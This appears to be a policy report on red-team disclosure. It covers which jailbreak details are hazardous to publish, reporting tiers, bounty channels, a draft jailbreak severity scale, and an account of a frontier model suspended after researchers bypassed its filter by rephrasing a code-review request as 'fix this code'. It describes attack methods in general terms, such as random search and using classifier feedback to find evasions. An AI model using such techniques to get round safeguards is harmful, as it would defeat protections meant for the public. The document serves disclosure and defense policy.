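The survey asks about any financial, governance or commercial ties between a company and its outside evaluators. This usefully adds to the checklist's entry on pay, since a testing firm may charge a modest fee for one job and still depend on the developer for most of its future work.

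## Which red-team details are dangerous to publish?

Readers need details of a red-team test to judge its result, but some of those details could also help an attacker. Security researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone do harm. An attention hazard draws an attacker's notice to a possibility they might have overlooked, without teaching them anything technical. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* calls its own main finding an attention hazard, because it shows that AI can help people with little training match experts. The paper reports the finding anyway, without any instructions, to give biosecurity specialists an early warning.

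### The case for withholding

Anyone who copies a working jailbreak prompt skips the search for one, which can take an expert hours on a well-defended model. The prompt works until the developer blocks it. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but expects to need weeks or months when an attack exposes a fundamental weakness.

A prompt may also work on the models of other developers, who may not have heard of it. Most of the 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues combined were already public, yet combinations of them still jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks.

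The method behind a prompt can be much more dangerous to publish than the prompt itself. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers and assumes that fixes take one day, publishing a prompt that every attacker could use for one day would raise the added deaths from about 1.3 a year to about 1.6. Publishing a method that let attackers build a new variation in 2 hours would raise them to about 26. But readers can often work out the method from the prompt.

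Harmful answers stay dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them, because the fix doesn't make instructions for a weapon any less useful. The material used to grade these answers may be even more dangerous, since a checklist of the key facts in a good answer is close to a summary of it, and a novice could use a biologist's corrections to learn which parts of the model's advice to trust.

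Information about the boundary between what a classifier blocks and what it allows can help attackers evade it. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a prompt has ten features, each with two possible forms, and gets through only if all ten are in the right form. An attacker who learns only whether each prompt got through may have to try all 1,024 combinations, but one who also learns how many features are wrong can change them one at a time and needs at most 11 tries.

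In biology, publishing a list of blocked topics can be hazardous. If someone is considering 200 approaches to a weapon and learns that a developer blocks detailed questions about only five, they can narrow their search to those five. They also gain the judgement of experts they could not have hired. A list that covers most of virology would not single out any particular approach, so a developer with a broad filter can describe it more freely.

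Nobody can take back a detail once it is public. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by its worst realistic harm instead of its most likely effect. In their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight open-weight models from 11.1% to 18.7%. Caution makes particular sense for these models because no developer can fix the copies people already run.

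### The case for openness

Withholding a detail protects the public only if attackers would struggle to find it themselves. Random search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 each, so if a developer kept one secret, a similarly equipped attacker could find another for about $58. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5, so a working prompt for that model would be worth much more to an attacker. Secrecy therefore does the most good for the best-defended models, although developers of the worst-defended models have the most flaws to hide.

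Secrecy can also leave most defenders unaware of a weakness long after attackers have learned of it, as Bellovin and Bush (2002) warn in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*. They give the example of an attack on the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. They think secrecy about the attack probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

Something similar could happen with AI safeguards if every developer has to discover the same weakness alone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse partly so that other developers can recognise the same patterns on their own platforms. The report also gives attackers some idea of what Anthropic notices. That seems acceptable, since attackers learn the same thing when Anthropic closes their accounts.

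Secrecy also hides weak safeguards from customers. A government choosing between two models can't tell which is better defended if both developers say only that they tested thoroughly. The developer with the weaker safeguards then has little commercial reason to improve them, and its rivals can't tell whether their own safeguards are better or worse.

### Would the safeguards survive if attackers knew the design?

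In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than the whole system. Computer security specialists have largely adopted this principle, and they distrust products that rely on a secret design.

The principle fits the general design of AI safeguards fairly well. Anthropic has published how its classifiers check requests and answers, along with the formula that combines two of their scores. An attacker can't do much with the formula without seeing the model's internal activity. If a developer's safeguards would fail once people learned that it filters answers as well as requests, they were already too weak.

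But a trained classifier has no key. An attacker wants to know which harmful requests it will miss, and even the developer has no list of those, because the classifier learns what to block from examples rather than written rules. Anyone who can use the model can find gaps by sending requests, though the developer can slow attackers down by closing their accounts.

Retraining the classifier is a little like changing a cryptographic key, since it moves the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. But some old attacks may still succeed, and the new boundary may block more legitimate work. Nobody can calculate how many successful attacks on a classifier remain undiscovered, the way a cryptographer can calculate how long it would take to try every possible key.

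The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 with inside information about its safeguards, which came close to Kerckhoffs's assumption that attackers know how a system works. The safeguards failed by his standard. This is a strong argument for giving trusted testers full information, but it doesn't mean OpenAI should publish that information, since the safeguards apparently can't yet withstand attackers who have it.

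### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreed period was traditionally a few months. The coordination centre CERT/CC has brokered such arrangements since 1988. They work well for software partly because a correct patch usually removes the flaw for good, so customers who install it no longer have to worry about who reads the report.

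Unlike a software company, a developer that hosts its model can protect every user at once by replacing a filter. But this repair is less certain to work than a software fix. In Anthropic's trial of its repair method, about one in 190 later attacks got through.

Retraining can also do more than a software patch. Anthropic reports that training against one category of jailbreak can also defend against quite different ones. Google is less optimistic, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views could be right if developers can block familiar attacks in days but need far longer to make models robust to new ones.

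Having fixed a jailbreak is a weaker reason to publish it than having fixed a software flaw. Before anyone releases the prompt, testers should at least have tried variations on it, and other developers should have tested it on their own models.

The public also has less need for technical details about a jailbreak than about a software flaw. A company running vulnerable software has to know about the flaw so that it can install the patch or switch the product off. Anthropic defends disclosing software vulnerabilities on similar grounds, arguing that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always in the national interest. But only the developer can fix a hosted model, so seeing the jailbreak prompt doesn't make users safer. Users do benefit from knowing that the jailbreak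 existed, what it unlocked and how long it worked.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts details by who should see them. It draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside experts, and recommends sharing a detail more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard.

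- **Public:** the research question, the field of biology, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should report the methods and results of public benchmarks in full.
- **Trusted networks:** complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to improve the model's performance. These networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors.
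- **Private:** specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Only people who need this information to reduce the risk should receive it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their techniques for improving a model's performance, though many wanted them to. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on this work. It would allow wider sharing of vulnerabilities after a patch or a set period, such as 12 months. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so after a 12-month wait customers would mostly be reading about a model they no longer used.

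Eight of the 18 kinds of information in the brief can move to another tier depending on the results. For example, a developer would normally publish its main findings but could keep them private if they revealed an exploitable flaw. This makes sense for any single report but distorts the public record. If ten developers test their filters, four find a serious flaw and only the other six publish, readers see only good results. The four could instead announce that they had run a test and would publish the result after a fix or by a stated date.

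The brief is also inconsistent about whether to disclose a serious flaw in a model that is already on sale. In one passage it favours naming the model so that outside security experts can help, but in another it says developers shouldn't publish the finding if the flaw could significantly increase biological risk. FAR.AI has in effect taken the first approach, since its leaderboard names Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and gives the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for each.

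Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The same could apply when they claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak. If testers found no working attack, the developer has much less to keep secret, and readers have more reason to ask how hard the testers tried.

### Sorting the details by audience

The table sorts common details by what they would give an attacker and an honest reader.

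| Detail | What an attacker gains | What a reader gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' hours, skills and pay, and the definition of success | A rough idea of the effort needed | The means to judge how strong the evidence is | Public |
| Number and severity of jailbreaks, and time to fix them | Some encouragement to keep trying | A sense of how often safeguards fail and for how long | Public, after a fix or a set date |
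| General design of the safeguards | Knowledge of which layers to expect | The chance to notice a missing layer | Public |
| Broad classes of attack tested | Little, as most are well known | Knowledge of what the test left out | Public |
| False-positive rate | Almost nothing | The cost to legitimate users | Public |
| Complete threat model | The routes to a weapon that experts fear most | A check on whether the test covered them | Vetted bodies |
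| Harmful test questions | Help with what to ask | A check on whether the questions were too easy | Vetted bodies, with a harmless sample for the public |
| Working prompts and the code that generates them | A ready-made attack | Proof of the flaw, and a way to test other models | Affected developers and vetted testers |
| Classifier thresholds and scores for each attempt | Feedback for improving an attack | A more demanding test | Vetted testers |
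| Detailed list of blocked biology topics | A guide to what matters | Certainty about which work the filter allows | Vetted bodies, with broad headings for the public |
| Harmful answers, grading checklists and experts' corrections | Direct help with a weapon | A check on the grading | Never circulated |

"Never circulated" means the material stays where the testers produced it. An authorised reviewer could inspect it there, but nobody would send copies, even to other vetted bodies.

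None of the twelve items in the reporting checklist requires a developer to publish a working prompt or a harmful answer, so a developer can meet nearly all of them without creating a serious hazard. The main exception is reporting an unfixed jailbreak on a named configuration, which would show attackers which configuration to target.

Maple and colleagues divide the details in a similar way. They publish each model's overall result, the scoring rules and the error rates of their automated grader, and describe attacks only by category. They withhold the exact attacks, prompts and code, but keep them for authorised reviewers. One of the consortium's members has reviewed the attacks.

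Maple and colleagues would tell developers about the general weakness but withhold the test prompts, and preventing misuse is only part of their reason. A developer that had the prompts could train its model to refuse them and get a better score without making the model much more robust. It could also tune the model's answers to satisfy a known automated grader. Withholding the prompts works for a benchmark, but not for a live jailbreak on a hosted model, because the developer needs the actual prompt to reproduce the problem.

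They also withhold each model's results for individual kinds of harm, because their grader makes too many mistakes and they had only 24 starting prompts for each kind. They plan to publish these results once they can give margins of error. But for weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more specific than an average across all the models. Gray Swan, by contrast, publishes attack success rates for biological and chemical weapons by model.

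For a hosted model, Gray Swan's approach seems better. Publishing that one model is twice as easy to break as another saves attackers some experimenting, but it also gives customers a comparison they can't make themselves and gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. With open weights, the developer can't fix it, so the information may stay useful to attackers for as long as people keep copies of the model.

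*BioDisclose* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how much hazardous biomedical detail models reveal under pressure. Its release policy replaces sensitive names, quantities and procedures with placeholders, so that researchers can study its 24 scenarios without the dangerous content. It also makes redacted attack templates public. Redaction makes the biology safer to publish, but if a template's persuasive wording survives, an attacker could fill in the blanks and reuse it.

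### The list of blocked cyber uses

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity work that the model's classifiers should block or allow. The classifiers should block ransomware, malware and the sabotage of power or water systems. Until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to only known defenders, they should also block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and the writing of exploits. They should allow debugging and installing patches.

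Some work falls between these, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find. Anthropic considers this work fairly safe and allows much of it, but blocks a large part as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

Attackers learn very little from the list, because they already know that ransomware is harmful and the list doesn't show which wording the classifiers miss. It is more useful to legitimate users. A penetration tester can see that the public product won't suit them, and a programmer whose debugging request fails can tell that the filter made a mistake. Outsiders can also argue with Anthropic about what it should block.

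A biology list as detailed as the cyber list would be riskier. The main forms of cyberattack are already in textbooks, but a biology list could single out the few steps that are hard to learn elsewhere. Anthropic could safely publish biology headings as broad as "virology" and "toxicology", but a virologist couldn't use them to predict which questions will get past the safeguards. Anthropic could give a longer list to the laboratories it has vetted.

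### What Anthropic left out of its ASL-3 report

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and analyses it was still refining.

The second reason is the strongest, and it probably explains why the details of the threat models are "internal only", although Anthropic doesn't say in the report which reason applies. The public version still gives the main assumptions. Anthropic expects attackers without expert knowledge to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that its protection is weaker when a little guidance would be enough, or when attackers take approaches to a weapon that Anthropic hasn't focused on. This shows readers where the argument could fail without revealing those approaches to attackers.

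Developers have a much weaker reason to withhold results that are merely preliminary, since they can publish them with a warning. Anthropic did this in an appendix to the same report, which gives what it calls preliminary results from its 24-person trial of a jailbreak.

The report also leaves out how the safeguards meet Anthropic's standard in products run by other companies, which Anthropic says it has "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider therefore can't tell whether their product has the same protection. Telling them would help attackers only if the protection is weaker, because it would point attackers to that route, and anyone with an account could probably find it by trying.

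Anthropic redacts its later risk reports as well, for example to protect details of its training methods. The contents page of one report lists an appendix whose title is also redacted, so readers can't tell what it covers.

### Reasons for silence that aren't about safety

A developer may also withhold red-team details to protect its reputation, its trade secrets or its position in court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside assessors could publish their findings, lists security, intellectual property, legal and reputational risks together as reasons to publish less. Of these, only the security risk clearly endangers the public.

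Developers have a reputational reason to play down their failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside red-teaming, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. It is more embarrassing for a company that discloses alone, because OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, for example, makes its safeguards look weaker than those of a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's are worse. A disclosure rule for every developer would remove much of this disadvantage.

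Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable reason to withhold details, because good classifiers are expensive to build and competitors might copy them. The Frontier Model Forum cites proprietary concerns as one reason to keep training data private. But publishing how often classifiers fail doesn't reveal how to build them, and Anthropic has published far more about the design of its own classifiers than a customer would need.

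Liability is harder to deal with because it can discourage a company from even writing a problem down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, the company takes three weeks to fix it, and someone uses it in the meantime. A dated record of the report would be evidence against the company. A developer that ignores reports has fewer such records, although a court might well hold the neglect against it.

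Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the same problem and suggested that legal protection would encourage companies to share what they know. It is difficult to decide how much protection to give. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm involving their most advanced models, but retreated from that position after public criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A narrower law could stop plaintiffs from using a company's timely, honest disclosure as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. Companies would then have less reason to stay silent but would still have reason to build good safeguards.

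Outsiders usually can't tell which of these motives led to a redaction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that exceptions for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity", and proposes a public log of what researchers withhold. Each entry would give the kind of material, the basic reason, when the decision will be reconsidered, and the names of the committee members who approved it. At least one member would come from outside the study.

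An entry for the ASL-3 report might record that Anthropic withheld its threat models because they could help attackers, and withheld its account of other companies' products because of commercial confidentiality. Critics could then challenge the second decision without asking Anthropic to publish anything dangerous.

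## How are jailbreaks found after release reported and graded?

People keep finding jailbreaks after a model's release. Someone then has to receive each report, decide how serious the flaw is, and make sure the developer fixes it. AI companies and governments had no agreed way of doing this in June 2026, when one report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

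### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told government officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

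On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody that night.

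The two sides describe the hours before the letter differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't provide details of the threat. An official said that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). These accounts can all be true, because even a quick change to Anthropic's classifiers usually takes at least a day. With a 90-minute deadline, withdrawal would have been the only option, and Anthropic didn't think the flaw justified it.

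On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the paper and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

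Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. Moussouris says this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and check the fix.

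Fable refused the task in one wording and did it in another, so this was a jailbreak by the usual definition, though a narrow one. Moussouris's real objection seems to be that the filter shouldn't have blocked the task. But as Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, an attacker could use the same request, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

Anthropic first said that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported a more worrying result. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this ability was what had alarmed the White House, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's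 banned model* (2026). He added that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic had a strong stake in this result, but the government and Amazon had the same paper and could have checked it.

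However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's paper, so it doesn't show how Fable would respond to the same request on code whose flaws weaker models can't find. Stamos says that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask it to find every security bug, and that Amazon doesn't claim otherwise. That is reassuring, but a wide range of tasks lies between Amazon's examples and the Linux kernel.

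The government has said less about its reasoning. Officials worried that Fable 5's cyber capabilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. They reportedly thought that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). One source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated.

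Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his agency had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. He also said this kind of letter didn't require a review by other departments. Outsiders still can't tell whether the evaluation compared Fable with weaker models.

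The administration and Anthropic may have been judging different things. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. If the worry was that any hole in Fable's safeguards might eventually expose Mythos, showing that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results wouldn't address it. Anthropic was judging this particular jailbreak, which had exposed very little.

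Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). The signatories know well how much these models help defenders, but their claims about the jailbreak itself are weaker evidence, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

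### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of disguising the same request.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the fix probably hindered attackers very little. It hindered ordinary users more, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defenders do such work every day and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

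Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. If CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too, it is hard to see why the department it belongs to had to issue the order restricting the model.

In announcing the decision, Lutnick attributed it to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

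By September, Anthropic let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). Users could therefore ask openly for much of what Amazon's researchers had got in June by rewording a request.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak's seriousness in the same terms. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

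| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks or targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of task |
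| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

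Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger. For example, if each point tripled it, a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as dangerous. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works every time.

The calculated level is a minimum, so graders can raise it but not lower it. They can raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others, or if it has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. This rule stops a company from lowering a bad result after calculating it, but the company can still score the axes leniently.

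The score for Amazon's finding depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implies a gain of zero, which would make the finding CJS-0. But an official who believed that the same request could bring out abilities unique to Mythos would score the gain above zero. The request was three words long and easy to find, which would then raise the total. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested.

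### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines one jailbroken model finding it then, when nothing else could, and another finding it today.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
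| What else can find it | Nothing, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Large | Zero |
| Next step | Score the other three axes | Stop |
| Result | A more severe level | CJS-0 |

The model's behaviour is the same in both columns. Only the tools available to everybody else have changed.

If the 2021 jailbreak found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. Graders could then use their discretion to raise the level, because Log4Shell was the kind of new and critical flaw that Anthropic has in mind.

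A moving baseline makes sense for measuring what one jailbreak adds, but it can lower a jailbreak's severity rating even as attackers as a whole become more dangerous. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, for example, every jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in Fable becomes less severe on the scale. Anthropic can also lower the severity ratings of Fable's jailbreaks by releasing a more capable Opus with looser filters. The scale is therefore useful for deciding which jailbreak a company should fix first, but a government can't use it to judge whether the overall danger is growing.

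Discoverability has a similar problem. A technique scores zero if it is hard to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This is a fair measure of immediate danger, but it means that a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement helps lower the official severity of the flaw they found, and a leak could quickly raise it. Developers should probably publish the four scores along with the level, so that readers can see whether a jailbreak got a low grade because it is weak or because it has been kept secret.

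Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and the government gave feedback. The draft came within weeks of a dispute in which Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing, and the scale's first axis makes that defence a grading rule. The rule is reasonable, since people were measuring uplift against existing tools long before June. Still, the scale will be used to grade jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, and the three named partners also sell or host AI models. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked academia, civil society and government for criticism.

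The grade also affects how quickly Anthropic acts. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it promises to start applying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks.

### Would the scale suit biology?

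Anthropic wrote the scale only for cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks, but a biology scale would need different axes and examples.

Capability gain would be much harder to measure for biological weapons. In June, Anthropic could give the same code to other models and see whether they found the flaws. Biology has no such quick check, and even the 2025 laboratory trial, which used safer stand-in tasks, was inconclusive. A biology score would therefore have to rely mainly on expert opinion, which a company could dispute more easily.

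Anthropic also couldn't rely on its June defence for many biology jailbreaks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A jailbreak that unlocked those capabilities would score high no matter how many other models were on the market.

The scale also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. That suits cybersecurity, where novices can already get many ready-made attack tools. But Anthropic's CB-1 level for biology and chemistry concerns help for people with only basic training. Under the present wording, a jailbreak that gave such help to thousands of them might get only a modest score for capability gain.

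Ease of weaponization would need a new definition for biology. A hacker may be able to turn a model's answer into an attack within minutes, whereas a biological weapon takes weeks or months of laboratory work. If graders counted that work, every biology jailbreak would look hard to use, but if they counted only the prompting, the score would leave out the obstacle that probably stops most people.

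Breadth could also be misleading, because one hard step can matter more than many easy ones. Graders could correct for this by raising the level, but they would have to do it so often that the calculated score would be much less useful.

A score of zero shouldn't mean the same thing in biology as it does in cybersecurity. If many models can already find a software flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable find it too, because defenders can then repair it. But instructions for growing a dangerous virus don't become useful to defenders once another company's model has given them out. A vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch, and attackers could use the instructions in the meantime. A biology scale would need to record how much harm a jailbreak could do separately from how much it adds to what attackers already have.

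### Where can researchers report a jailbreak?

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They know the channels well, but FAR.AI might gain work from some of the changes they propose.

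| Channel | Who can use it | What happens to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, including biology | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts and who sign a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic grades it and can pay for it. The researcher can't disclose it without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bounty for the same risks | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts and who sign a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI grades it and can pay for it. The agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
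| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, with no confidentiality agreement | No payment. The researcher can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers |
| Google's feedback tools | Any user | The user can flag a response but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens |
| Meta's security programme | Security researchers | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
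| SpaceXAI's security programme | Security researchers | Jailbreaks are out of scope. The company directs people to an email address |

The exclusions matter because a security programme usually sets out what researchers may do without breaking the company's rules. Trying to get harmful answers from a model violates most developers' usage policies, so someone who tests a model outside a bounty may lack legal protection.

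Google's feedback tools are poorly suited to reporting a universal jailbreak. A user can mark one answer as unsafe or report illegal content, but the forms have no place to explain the technique. SpaceXAI's email address may not be much better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

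Researchers who want to report a biology jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic must accept confidentiality terms. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks "(even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that still works, but not for a general description of a jailbreak that Anthropic fixed a year ago.

The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning other companies. Suppose one technique works on four developers' models, and each developer needs five days to fix it. If the researcher can tell all four on the same day, all four models are fixed within five days. If the agreement with the first developer prevents the researcher from telling the others, their models stay vulnerable until somebody else finds the technique, and that person may be an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the legal position as ambiguous,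 which is probably enough to keep a cautious researcher silent.

Strict terms can discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement and complained that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a flaw. Some jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead. These comments aren't evidence of how many skilled researchers stay away, but the developer can't learn about the jailbreaks found by any who do.

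Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a more open arrangement is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic launched the programme after the government suspended Fable. That seems likely, though harmful biology answers also stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. That danger justifies keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding researchers to tell another developer that its model has the same weakness.

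### A shared clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make on their own:

- Limit confidentiality agreements to harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could warn governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the standard for a serious jailbreak, in enough detail for an expert to apply it. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert, and the company would have to report how often its leaders overruled that expert.
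- Keep reporting programmes open all year and cover both weapons and cyberattacks, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product.
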